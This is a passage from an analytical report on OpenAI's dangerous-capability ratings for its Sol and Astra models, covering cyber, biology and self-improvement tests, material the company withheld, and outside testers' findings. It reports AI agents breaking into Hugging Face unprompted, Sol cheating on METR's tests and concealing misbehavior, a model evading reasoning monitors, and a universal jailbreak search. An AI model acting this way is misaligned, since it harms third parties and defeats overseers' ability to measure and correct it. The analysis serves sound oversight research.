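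| SRE-Bench | Understanding programs without their source code | Not in use | 99.2% within four attempts; Sol 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Breaking into software like that in OpenAI's own systems | Not in use | 10 of 22 targets; Sol 1 of 22 |
| Expert-led tests | Attacking a real browser and operating system | Not in use | Working exploits for both |

By September, OpenAI had dropped every test it had tied to a threshold in July, including the new capture-the-flag set, which had lasted eight weeks. The three informational tests became part of the case for Critical, still without thresholds. OpenAI changed the scoring or the conditions of each of these three, so Astra's results can be compared with the Sol results in the September card but not with those from July.

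As a result, OpenAI has published no test with a stated threshold for Critical that Sol fails and Astra passes. The closest substitute is to compare Sol's results in VulnLMP with Astra's in the expert-led tests. Both give the model a lot of time and the source code of real, well-defended software. Sol never produced a complete exploit, while Astra produced one for a browser and another for an operating system. The conditions differed, and OpenAI didn't report giving Sol the expert-led tests, but the contrast is still a convincing reason to rate Astra higher.

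Whether Astra meets the definition is less clear, because the definition requires exploits for "many" hardened critical systems and the experts' account covers two. Sandbox Bench adds some breadth. All but one of its flaws were previously unknown, so at least nine of Astra's ten successes there probably involved previously unknown flaws. But OpenAI describes the software tested there as only a first layer of defense, with stronger barriers behind it. The security firm Irregular found serious flaws in other real products with Astra's help but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

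OpenAI was probably right not to wait for more evidence. Once a model has broken into a browser and an operating system, each within two days, it would be reckless to assume that most other systems are safe. But OpenAI had to judge what two successes imply, because no published rule settles it. If that judgment is wrong, it errs on the side of caution, since a Critical rating brings the strictest safeguards. The decision also shows roughly what OpenAI accepts as evidence of Critical capability, so readers can use it to re-examine the rating OpenAI gave Sol in July.

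### Does the Hugging Face incident contradict the GPT-5.6 rating?

OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 card on July 9, 2026. Over the next four days, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers to ExploitGym. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the break-in until July 20, so the card couldn't have reflected it.

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) attributed the intrusion to a combination of models, including Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A model with a published rating below Critical had apparently helped break into another company. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if this wasn't Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much better how the threshold works.

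OpenAI later gave a fuller account in which Sol has a smaller role. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, one Sol agent reproduced an exploit already developed by the research model's agents and ran code on a Hugging Face server, but its attempts to get wider access failed. Other Sol agents retrieved small amounts of private data, in one case with a credential that another agent had shared.

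Astra wasn't involved in the intrusion. In a separate test on July 19, a different unreleased model from the same family used material left over from the earlier activity to gain administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems.

On this account, the incident doesn't show that Sol was Critical, because repeating an attack that another model has worked out is much easier than inventing one. Sol's part in the incident is consistent with the VulnLMP results, in which it found promising flaws but couldn't complete the task alone.

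The research model's part is harder to reconcile with a confident rule-out. OpenAI says the model is comparable in scale to Sol and that its training emphasized persistence and collaboration between agents. If that training explains most of the difference between the two models, someone who could retrain a model like Sol might get far more capability out of it than VulnLMP did. OpenAI had acknowledged in the GPT-5.6 card that fine-tuning could reveal abilities its tests had missed. But models of similar size can differ in many other ways, so this is only a reason to doubt the rule-out.

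There is also disagreement about whether an attack like this one is Critical. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argued that expert assessments and benchmarks had already suggested leading models could carry out this kind of attack. This fits a High rating, which covers attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, while Critical refers to "hardened" ones. Version 2 of the Framework doesn't specify how well defended a target must be to count as either, so the answer depends largely on how good one thinks Hugging Face's defenses were.

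Fortune also reported the view that Critical might require a more severe flaw that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. The definition partly supports this, since its first condition requires exploits "of all severity levels". But the second condition, about new attack strategies, doesn't mention severity, and a model needs to meet only one of the two.

OpenAI evidently hadn't designated the research model Critical, because on September 1 it called Astra its first model at that level. Yet the research model had found several unknown flaws and compromised a company's production systems without anyone asking it to, and the Critical threshold applies to internal models too. In a July 28 update, OpenAI promised to review the incident with the Safety Advisory Group under the Framework once its investigation was complete. It doesn't appear to have published the group's conclusion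 or a rating for the model, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI judged the attack to be below Critical or never applied the definition to it.

### Five new self-improvement tests, no stated thresholds

OpenAI also changed its self-improvement tests with GPT-5.6. It dropped Monorepo-Bench, in which models make requested code changes, because the test was becoming saturated. It dropped OPQA after finding that some of the problems were impossible to solve under the test conditions. This is apparently the test on which GPT-5 scored only 2%. That score is weaker evidence that GPT-5 was below High if some of the problems were unsolvable, though it is low enough that the conclusion was probably right.

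| New test | Task | OpenAI's written assessment of GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find the causes of 41 real bugs in OpenAI's experiments | Sol and Terra are meaningfully better than GPT-5.5 but solve only some of the bugs |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware | Sol performs strongly |
| NanoGPT | Make a small language model train faster on one processor | Sol and Terra are substantially better than GPT-5.5 |
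| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve an open model's score on a benchmark within five hours | Sol and Terra beat GPT-5.5 but often rely on a narrow set of strategies |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 machine-learning competition problems | None; results in a chart |

In the card's overviews for biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI groups the tests by the threshold they relate to. The self-improvement overview has no such grouping and no indicative thresholds. OpenAI shows the scores in charts, describes most of them in words and concludes that all three models are below High. It doesn't say how many tests a model would have to pass, or what passing would mean.

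NanoGPT has the most obvious yardstick. The score is the share of the original training time that the model manages to save:

score = (original time − new time) / original time

The best human solution scores 72.38%, which means it cuts training time to about 28% of the original, a 3.6-fold speedup. Readers can compare a model's score with that figure, but OpenAI doesn't say whether matching the best human would count towards High. That would be a demanding standard, since High refers to a capable mid-career engineer, not the best in the world.

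On PostTrainBench Lite, a model gets 0 if its changes to the open model bring no improvement and 1 if the result matches a version that the open model's developers had already trained to follow instructions. Scores stop at 1, so the test can't measure anything better. In MLE-Bench Revised, OpenAI ranks each answer against strong solutions that it generated with a lot of computing power. This compares the model with an AI setup that used more computing power, so it gives little information about how the model compares with an engineer.

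OpenAI's written reasons for the rating mostly concern what the tests leave out. It noted, for instance, that NanoGPT uses a small training setup and doesn't show that a model could design and run training at the scale of OpenAI's largest models. That is true, but it also weakens the case for ruling the capability out, because if doing well on a test can't establish a capability, a result on that test is also poor evidence that the capability is missing. The observations about PostTrainBench Lite are more useful because they describe actual failures, which a mid-career research engineer would be expected to avoid. The models kept returning to the same few strategies, and at higher reasoning settings they sometimes focused on the benchmark so narrowly that their results got worse.

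The definition of High is about how much a model helps OpenAI's researchers, and none of the five tests measures that directly. Records of how staff use the models, or a trial comparing teams with and without them, would be more direct evidence. The outside evaluator METR judged that Sol wouldn't enable fully automated AI research, but full automation is closer to the definition of Critical.

### How close was GPT-6 Astra to High?

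OpenAI used the same five tests for GPT-6 Astra and again concluded that the model was below High. This time, it mentioned a threshold for one of them, the debugging test, but the text doesn't give its value. Astra scored 78.05% on that test, or 32 of the 41 bugs, and OpenAI wrote that this was still below its indicative threshold.

That leaves readers unable to tell a narrow miss from a clear one. Astra would have needed only one more bug to meet an 80% threshold, but seven more to meet a 95% threshold. The small number of bugs adds to the uncertainty. With the formula used earlier for the biology tests, the 95% interval around Astra's score runs from about 65% to 91%. Chance could not easily explain missing a threshold above 91%, but if the threshold was lower, Astra might have met it on another set of 41 similar bugs.

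OpenAI repeated its July interpretation of the result almost word for word, saying that the models solve "only a subset" of difficult debugging tasks. That is literally true of a model that solves 32 out of 41, but these bugs had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. A model that can find the causes of more than three quarters of them already does a valuable part of a research engineer's work. It may well be unable to do other parts, such as choosing what to investigate or running a long project, and explaining those limits would have been a better argument for the rating.

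OpenAI's comments on the other tests are even less detailed. It wrote that Astra performed strongly on KernelGen and beat Sol on NanoGPT, and it showed the results for PostTrainBench Lite and MLE-Bench Revised in charts without comment. It mentioned no thresholds for these four tests, so readers can't tell from the text whether Astra passed some of them.

### GPT-6.2 Astra reaches High

Eleven weeks later, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol below High. The statement of the GPT-6.2 ratings, which Mowshowitz quotes, contains no scores or thresholds and refers readers to separate sections of the card for the evidence on each category. The part of the card about safeguards also includes a section on threat modeling for self-improvement.

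The new rating suggests that GPT-6 Astra had been fairly close to High, although a model can improve a lot in eleven weeks. The debugging test could measure little further improvement, because GPT-6 Astra had failed to solve only nine bugs. If OpenAI kept the test and its threshold, a model rated High could solve at most nine more. With so few bugs left, the test can't show how far past the threshold a model has gone, which readers would need to know to judge whether it is approaching Critical.

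According to Mowshowitz's summary of the card, GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors of its reasoning. This doesn't undermine the High rating, because a model can't pass a hard test by deliberately doing badly. But as in biology, it makes a Critical rating harder to rule out.

OpenAI went beyond the security controls that the rating requires and increased its monitoring and alignment checks. Mowshowitz credited the company for acknowledging the rating but didn't expect the extra measures to be enough when they would matter most.

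OpenAI described GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model at this level that it was "deploying externally". That wording leaves open whether a model used only inside the company had reached High earlier. This capability matters most in internal use, because the concern is that a model will speed up OpenAI's own research. The disclosure promise in section 5.2 doesn't clearly cover a model that is only used internally.

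## What is withheld as hazardous, and is the withholding justified?

OpenAI has good reasons to keep some of its evidence secret, especially its scenarios for new biological threats and details of unpatched software flaws. But this secrecy explains few of the gaps that stop readers from checking a rating. OpenAI gives no reason for most of the missing thresholds, sample sizes and explanations, and publishing them would carry little risk.

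### What OpenAI leaves out, and the reasons it gives

An information hazard is true information that could help someone cause harm if it became public. OpenAI uses the term for its biological threat scenarios. For cybersecurity, OpenAI instead refers to attackers and to software that may still be unpatched. The table lists the main omissions from the preparedness sections OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and for GPT-6 Astra in September.

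| What OpenAI left out | Card | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Four scenarios for new biological threats | GPT-5.6 | Information hazard |
| Three scenarios for known pathogens | Astra | Information hazard |
| Parts of the internal Safeguards Report | Both | Unsuitable for the public, for example because attackers could use them |
| The browser and operating system that Astra broke into, their settings, and how the exploits worked | Astra | Some systems may still have the flaws |
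| The software in Sandbox Bench | Astra | OpenAI is still reporting the flaws to the developers |
| The protein-binding data | Both | None, though OpenAI calls the data proprietary |
| The level of suspicious activity that triggers a review of an account | Both | None |
| The software that Sol attacked in VulnLMP, and the number of runs | GPT-5.6 | None |
| The High threshold for the debugging test | Astra | None |
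| How the Safety Advisory Group weighed the evidence | Both | None |

The Framework also allows OpenAI to redact or summarize results to protect intellectual property, but that reason hardly appears in either card; the closest mention is the word "proprietary."

OpenAI may have a good reason for withholding a detail even when it doesn't give one. If it published the level of suspicious activity that triggers a review, an abuser could stay just below it. Naming the software in VulnLMP might point attackers to products in which Sol had found promising flaws. It is much harder to see how publishing the number of VulnLMP runs or the debugging threshold would be dangerous.

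### How much of the Safeguards Report becomes public

In both cards, OpenAI calls its account of the safeguards a public summary of the internal Safeguards Report, as it has since GPT-5. The GPT-5.6 summary takes up about 11 of the card's 80 pages. Readers can't tell how much of the full report it covers, because OpenAI doesn't give the report's length or list its contents.

Attackers would benefit from parts of the full report, such as prompts that got past the safeguards. But OpenAI can publish evidence about a weakness without explaining how to exploit it, as it does in the GPT-5.6 summary. OpenAI searched automatically for universal jailbreaks, which get around a model's safeguards for many different requests, and tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak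 barely reduced the model's capability. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time at first and 0% after OpenAI had strengthened them. Readers can judge from these results how serious the attack was and whether the fix worked, without the summary giving attackers the technique.

OpenAI is less open about the risk that remains after safeguards. The internal report is supposed to estimate it, but in the public summary OpenAI concludes only that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A rough estimate, with the assumptions behind it, would help readers decide whether they agree. A high estimate might encourage some attackers, but it wouldn't show them how to get past the safeguards.

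### Four secret scenarios and a 93.5% recall figure

The GPT-5.6 card describes how OpenAI is preparing for future models that reach Critical in biology. OpenAI developed four scenarios for new biological threats, with feedback from independent experts and its Frontier Risk Council, an advisory group. It showed the scenarios to selected third parties, and this work led to six proxy tasks, which stand in for the scenarios in tests. Red-teamers, who play the part of attackers, attempted the tasks. OpenAI reported that its safeguards achieved "an early 93.5% recall" on key prompts from those attempts.

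OpenAI was right to withhold the four biological scenarios. It names its three worst-case cybersecurity scenarios in the same card, including a multibillion-dollar intrusion into international banking systems, but those ideas are familiar and hard to carry out. Coming up with a new biological threat may itself be difficult, which is why OpenAI counts creative ideation among the obstacles to Critical capability. Publishing four expert-reviewed ideas would remove that obstacle for everyone, however weak OpenAI's models were.

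The recall figure is a different matter, because OpenAI published it without the information that readers need to interpret it. Recall is the share of the cases a detector should catch that it does catch:

recall = caught / (caught + missed)

A recall of 93.5% means that the safeguards missed 6.5% of the prompts they should have stopped, or about one in 15. How reassuring that is depends partly on the number of prompts, which OpenAI doesn't give. Catching 29 of 31 prompts would give a recall of 93.5%, and so would catching 935 of 1,000. With the Wilson formula, which suits small samples with scores near 100%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 98% for the smaller sample and from about 92% to 95% for the larger.

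OpenAI also doesn't explain what made a prompt "key". If its staff counted only the most plainly dangerous prompts, the safeguards would probably do worse against a careful attacker's disguised requests. Without seeing the tasks, readers can't judge how difficult they were, how closely they resembled the scenarios, or whether OpenAI had already tuned its safeguards on similar prompts. OpenAI doesn't give a false-alarm rate for the tasks either, and a system could reach 100% recall by blocking every question about biology, including those biologists need answered for their work.

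Even an exact miss rate for single prompts wouldn't show how well the safeguards protect against a whole project. Suppose a project requires three forbidden answers and the safeguards miss each prompt independently with 6.5% probability. An attacker with one try at each prompt would get all three answers about 0.03% of the time (0.065³), but an attacker who could rephrase one request ten times would get through at least once about 49% of the time (1 − 0.935¹⁰). OpenAI expects attackers to need repeated, tailored help, so its threat model relies on the first effect, and account bans limit the second. Neither calculation holds if an attacker finds a universal jailbreak, because a technique that gets one prompt through will probably work for the others too.

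Most of these questions have nothing to do with the content of the scenarios. OpenAI could publish the number of prompts, its definition of a key prompt and the false-alarm rate without revealing any threat.

Two months later, in the Astra card, OpenAI wrote that it was developing four Critical scenarios, but it didn't update the recall figure in that passage. It also withheld three High scenarios, each with a different pathogen and kind of attacker, and again showed them to selected third parties. In July, it had still referred readers to the GPT-5 card for details of its main High example, which involved a respiratory virus. The case for secrecy is somewhat weaker for the High scenarios, because the threats are already known. But OpenAI uses the scenarios to work out how an attacker would get from start to finish, and such a plan could be most useful to novices, the group the High threshold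 is about.

OpenAI did publish useful information about the process. It held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity experts, which helped it define five obstacles to monitor: creative ideation, novel design, laboratory assistance, operational assistance and laboratory automation. In the same card, OpenAI labels all four of its current Critical biology tests "novel design", so readers can tell without seeing a threat scenario that the other four obstacles have no test with a Critical threshold.

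### What the Frontier Model Forum recommends

OpenAI cites the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) to justify withholding the scenarios. The Forum is an industry body that OpenAI helped to found. It based the brief on discussions with experts and describes it as its member companies' preliminary thinking, so the brief isn't an independent standard. The brief sorts information into three tiers.

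| Tier | Who should see it | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | The research question, the general field, an outline of the methods, participants' expertise, the method of analysis, the main results and the study's limitations |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers, key vendors and third-party facilitators | Fully specified threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of the results, and the techniques that testers used to enhance the model |
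| Private | The developer and, where appropriate, evaluators and government agencies | Specific weaknesses of a model, training data and private datasets |

The Forum wants developers to share information more widely only when they are highly confident that this won't create a hazard, including an "attention hazard", where publicity gives people the idea of misusing AI. Some items can change tier depending on the results. For instance, developers should normally name the model they tested, but not if the results point to a weakness that someone could exploit to cause serious biological harm. They can share a weakness more widely once they have fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

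The Frontier Model Forum advises sharing full threat models only with trusted contacts and keeping those for the most severe threats mostly private. OpenAI's treatment of the threat scenarios closely fits this advice.

In other respects, OpenAI publishes less than the Forum recommends. The Forum wants public reports on benchmarks to include one example question, with any hazardous details removed. The text of the GPT-5.6 card contains no example from any of the four tests for High biology. An example would help readers judge whether a question tests hands-on knowledge or could be answered from a textbook.

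Many of the Forum's experts wanted developers to publish their elicitation methods, but too few agreed for the Forum to put these in the public tier. As a compromise, the Forum suggests publishing general principles, such as the use of tools, or the number of hours testers spent. OpenAI mentions prompting and scaffolding in general terms but doesn't say how many hours testers spent on its capability tests. That number would be especially useful for judging a rule-out.

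Some experts also told the Forum that developers should be more open when they claim that a model *lacks* a dangerous capability. If the claim is true, details of the test are less likely to help anyone misuse the model, and outsiders need those details to review the claim. By this reasoning, OpenAI should publish more about its tests for Critical biology than for High. However, the details would be most dangerous if the developer was wrong about the model. The argument also doesn't apply to the threat scenarios, which could help an attacker who never used the model.

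OpenAI could find some support in the brief for not explaining how it weighed its biology results, because the Forum puts detailed interpretation in the middle tier. But the Forum also wants the public to have enough detail to assess the analysis critically. The brief covers only biology, so it doesn't support any of the omissions in cybersecurity or self-improvement.

### Which secrets prevent harm?

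OpenAI has two good reasons to withhold biology questions and laboratory protocols. Some of the questions cover steps in making a biological threat, so a full set with answers could help someone make one. Publication would also spoil the test for later models.

The second reason no longer applies once OpenAI retires a test. It could now list the retired capture-the-flag challenges, which were all public to begin with, so that outsiders could rerun the test on any model they can access. Publishing the tacit-knowledge questions in biology, which OpenAI is considering retiring, would still risk helping an attacker.

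The case for secrecy about unpatched flaws is at least as strong, but it too is temporary. Security researchers usually report a flaw privately to the software's developer and publish the details after a fix is available. OpenAI privately reported the flaws that Astra found. Once users have installed the fixes, OpenAI could name the browser and the operating system, but it set no date for doing so. Naming them would let readers judge whether they were hardened targets.

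On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. Withholding these details seems reasonable, since the fix is to move to different algorithms, and the two companies do not expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described two other attacks in detail, but those affected no systems in use.

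Partial disclosure has drawbacks. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets. The companies also withheld the exact dates of their discoveries. Dates would probably help an attacker much less than the name of an algorithm, and outsiders would need them to check that the companies reported the weaknesses promptly.

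Sample sizes, human baselines and error bars carry far less risk than any of this. OpenAI already publishes them for some tests of dangerous knowledge. When it told Astra to do badly on such a test, it reported using 400 questions, with three attempts at each, and showed 95% confidence intervals. It could do the same for every test behind a rating.

OpenAI's choices about which thresholds to publish are almost the opposite of what you would expect if hazard were the reason for withholding them. It publishes indicative thresholds for its main biology tests, including those for Critical, even though biology is where published details could do the most harm. It withholds the threshold for its test of debugging OpenAI's own research experiments, which has no obvious use to a criminal. A competitor might learn a little from it about how OpenAI judges research ability, but OpenAI has already published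 Astra's score on the test.

A future model that was trying to hide its abilities could deliberately do badly without knowing the exact thresholds. It wouldn't need to read them in its training data and score just below them.

Although the Framework has no formula for turning scores into ratings, OpenAI could explain each judgment, for example why 32 out of 41 bugs was not enough for a High rating in self-improvement. A full explanation in biology might refer to secret threat models, which OpenAI could leave out, but it is hard to see what it would need to withhold in self-improvement.

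### Can harmless details be dangerous in combination?

The best argument for withholding ordinary details is that someone could combine them. An attacker who had results for several models, broken down by topic, might work out where a model is most capable and where its safeguards are weakest, even if no single result showed this.

Readers can already draw conclusions of this kind from figures that OpenAI has published. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that its monitoring system had a recall of 87.7% on biology prompts, 89.7% on the model's answers and 94.8% overall. The system therefore missed 12.3% of the prompts. If all three figures come from the same conversations, and the overall figure counts a conversation as caught when the system flagged either the prompt or the answer, then it missed both in 5.2% of conversations. When a dangerous prompt got past the system, the answer would then have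 done so too about 42% of the time (5.2 / 12.3), compared with 10.3% across all conversations. This would mean that the two checks tend to miss the same conversations, which none of the three figures shows by itself.

An overall recall figure helps readers judge the safeguards but is almost no use to an attacker, who would need to know which conversations get through. A breakdown of recall by topic, or by stage of a biological project, would come much closer to revealing that, so OpenAI is right to be careful with such breakdowns.

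The argument for withholding is much less convincing for the details missing from the capability ratings. The number of VulnLMP runs and the debugging threshold describe OpenAI's tests, not its defenses, so someone who combined them would mainly learn how much to trust the ratings.

OpenAI also sometimes accepts some risk of this kind. It reported that Sol avoided unsafe answers to 94.3% of its most severe biology test prompts, compared with 95.8% for GPT-5.5, and called this a slight regression in safety. An attacker could conclude that the newer model was a slightly easier target. OpenAI presumably published the comparison because the difference is small and other safeguards remain if the model fails to refuse.

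Without some limit, the argument about combinations would justify withholding almost anything. Only people with access to the full material can test it, because outsiders can't see what the missing details reveal together. OpenAI already shows its threat scenarios to selected third parties, and it could ask them to confirm publicly that each omission is necessary. It could also list what it has left out and why, as California requires for redactions, and set a date for reconsidering each item.

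## What do outside testers' own reports add?

Outside testers can run versions of a model that the public never gets, including some without safeguards. Their reports support several of OpenAI's scores, and METR's also contains results and warnings that OpenAI left out of its summary. The reports are less useful for judging a rating, because testers mostly measure what a model can do and OpenAI then decides what the results mean.

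### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) published its report on Sol on June 26, 13 days before the date on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card. METR set out to estimate Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

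Sol cheated too often for the test to work. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one task, Sol put exploits in its interim submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests that would decide its grade. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software.

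The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts those attempts.

| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all; it discards the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure makes the estimate too low if Sol could have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting it as success makes the estimate too high if Sol cheated because it couldn't. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks, which matter most for a model this capable, and produced an interval whose top is almost 900 times its bottom. METR did not consider any of the three figures, including the 270-hour estimate, a robust measurement.

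The test therefore set no upper limit on Sol's ability, so it couldn't show that Sol was below a given threshold. METR still concluded that Sol would not fully automate AI research and was below Critical in self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on scores from other benchmarks that OpenAI had supplied. METR did not say whether Sol was below High, which is what OpenAI had to decide.

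### What OpenAI left out of its summary

In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI accurately reported METR's main result, that it had detected an "unusually high" rate of cheating and didn't consider the time horizon robust, and linked to the full report. But it left out all three estimates, both examples and the comparison with other models. Someone who read only OpenAI's summary would learn that the measurement had failed, but not that the estimates ranged from 11 hours to more than 270.

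OpenAI and METR also differ on why Sol cheated. OpenAI suggested that Sol had become better at following instructions and that training had made it more persistent, so it sometimes kept pursuing a task beyond the rules of the test. METR pointed to the model's own tendencies, describing Sol as having "overt undesirable propensities, including cheating and concealing misbehavior", but noted that the wording of prompts and tasks can also affect how often it cheats.

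These explanations are compatible, because training for persistence might well produce a model that cheats. But OpenAI's version makes the cheating look like a side effect of an improvement, and persistence does not explain concealment well. According to METR, the incidents OpenAI told it about included some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. OpenAI discussed misaligned behavior elsewhere in the card but did not mention concealment in its summary of METR's findings.

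A smaller discrepancy concerns the evidence behind METR's conclusion. OpenAI wrote that METR had considered incident reports, along with other test results, when it judged that Sol couldn't automate AI research. In its own report, METR instead used the incidents to assess how well OpenAI would detect a dangerously misaligned model.

METR was fairly reassuring on that question. Because OpenAI's monitoring had caught the misbehavior and OpenAI had shared it, METR thought the company would probably notice worse tendencies too. METR also warned that if later models misbehaved much less, they might have learned to avoid detection, and that no ordinary test before release could settle whether they had. OpenAI's summary left out both the reassurance and the warning.

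The Hugging Face break-in began about two weeks after METR published its report. Sol played only a small part in it, but the agents' behavior resembled METR's examples, though on a much larger scale. METR's report gave readers better warning of it than OpenAI's summary did.

### What SecureBio found in biology

OpenAI's summary of SecureBio's work on Sol matches the tester's own account more closely. SecureBio found that a version representative of the planned launch version beat every model it had previously tested on three of its four knowledge tests. OpenAI published the best scores on all four, including 53.5% in virology, close to the 55.5% from OpenAI's own virology test. OpenAI and SecureBio both disclose that a version without safeguards found a way to get past software that checks DNA orders for dangerous sequences, and that the method would be inconvenient in practice.

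OpenAI also included SecureBio's uncomfortable conclusion that Sol could substantially help some people, such as laboratory experts with little computing experience, although the model had important limitations in judgment and communication.

SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra, published on December 2, adds a finding about safeguards. SecureBio received access on October 26 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. It received updated versions on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the model's release. All the versions it tested used the same underlying model with different safeguards. Some had the full set the public would get. Others had the biological classifiers switched off. These automatic filters work alongside the model and can block a request the model would have answered. A "railfree" version had neither the filters nor the model's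 own biological safeguards.

Switching off only the filters shows whether a model refuses dangerous requests by itself. SecureBio asked models in this condition for help evading the checks on DNA orders. Earlier models had refused every time, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra tested this way refused only 2.1% of the requests. It sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and still helped with the evasion. The substitution lowers the immediate risk, but an attacker could apply the same technique to a dangerous sequence.

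After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every test request with the filters off. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the filters would probably have stopped an ordinary user even without the fix. SecureBio still considered the model's own refusals important, because an attacker may get past the filters and OpenAI can switch them off for approved customers.

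This weakness affects whether the safeguards are sufficient, not the biology rating, and OpenAI's capability scores couldn't have revealed it. An outside test led to a fix before release. SecureBio published its own account 15 days after the release.

SecureBio's scores also provide a rough check on OpenAI's, if readers allow for how each handles refusals. SecureBio leaves out the questions a model refuses, while OpenAI counts them as correct. Suppose a model refuses 20 questions out of 100 and gets 48 of the other 80 right. It scores 60% by SecureBio's method and 68% by OpenAI's. OpenAI's method is more cautious for ruling out a capability.

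SecureBio measured a virology score of about 58% for GPT-6 Astra. On OpenAI's own virology test, the model scored 55.78% before OpenAI adjusted for refusals and 63.11% afterward. SecureBio's figure falls between the two, as expected if the questions are similar. This is good evidence that OpenAI reported its virology score honestly, though it doesn't show that 31% was the right threshold.

### What outside tests add on cybersecurity

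For GPT-5.6, OpenAI summarized tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute and the security firm Irregular. The institute ran Sol on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Sol completed it in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 7% of the time (Fisher's exact test), so Sol was probably better, but the evidence isn't overwhelming. Sol never finished a second simulation, which had more security controls. The institute concluded that Sol could attack at least small, weakly defended networks if someone gave it access and told it to attack.

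Irregular tested Sol on FrontierCyber, which uses real products with no planted flaws. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges and none of the nine hardest ones it attempted. It found some serious, previously unknown flaws, including one that let read-only users of a widely used database change and delete data. Irregular reported that Sol still struggled with hardened targets. These results support OpenAI's decision to rate Sol High but not Critical.

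The figure of 19 is a poor baseline for later models, though. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol solved 34 of 226 challenges on a later version of the benchmark, while Astra solved 86. Sol's success rate had risen from about 10% to 15% overall, and from 6% to 17% on the challenges labeled Hard, possibly because the set of challenges had changed. A reader who compared Astra's result with the one in the July card would conclude that Astra was about four times as successful as Sol, but on the same challenges the ratio was about two and a half.

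Irregular's report also shows how much its scores vary. On a set of short tasks, Sol averaged 91% for finding and exploiting flaws in the July card and 85% in the later report. Differences of a few points between models on these tasks therefore mean very little. Astra's gain on long attack scenarios, from 27% to 59%, is much too large to dismiss as this kind of variation.

#### The UK's hardest simulated network

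In December, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported a result missing from OpenAI's published tests. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved the network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time.

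Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the number of runs and the costs:

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 11 of 11 that finished | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | $429 | $168 |

Both models have OpenAI's highest cybersecurity rating, so the rating doesn't distinguish between them. On this network, the newer model needed less than half the time and money that the older one did.

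According to Constantin, the institute thought the results supported OpenAI's view that both models are Critical. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that Zero Energy tests whether a model can discover an attack path and exploit it autonomously. The test is useful evidence because Sol fails it and Astra passes it, whereas OpenAI had to rely on different tests for the two models. It also bears on the part of the Critical definition about planning and carrying out whole attacks, which OpenAI's attacks on a browser and an operating system covered less directly.

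The model succeeded in all 12 runs, so its true success rate on this network is above about 78%, at 95% confidence (0.05^(1/12)). This doesn't measure its chances on other networks, because all 12 runs attacked the same one. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also reports that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Whether the network counts as a "hardened" target is again a matter of judgment.

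Irregular's finding that Astra made no successful attack on a fully hardened target is compatible with the previous result, although the two seem to conflict. Irregular mostly tested individual products, and a company's network can be vulnerable because of how its parts fit together, even if each product is well protected. Given both results, a reader could still think that Astra falls slightly short of Critical.

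These results support OpenAI's decision to rate GPT-6 Astra Critical, which it made three months before the institute published them. They also make OpenAI's July rating of Sol look more justified, because Sol failed the same test with its safeguards off.

### Jailbreaks, cheating and underperformance

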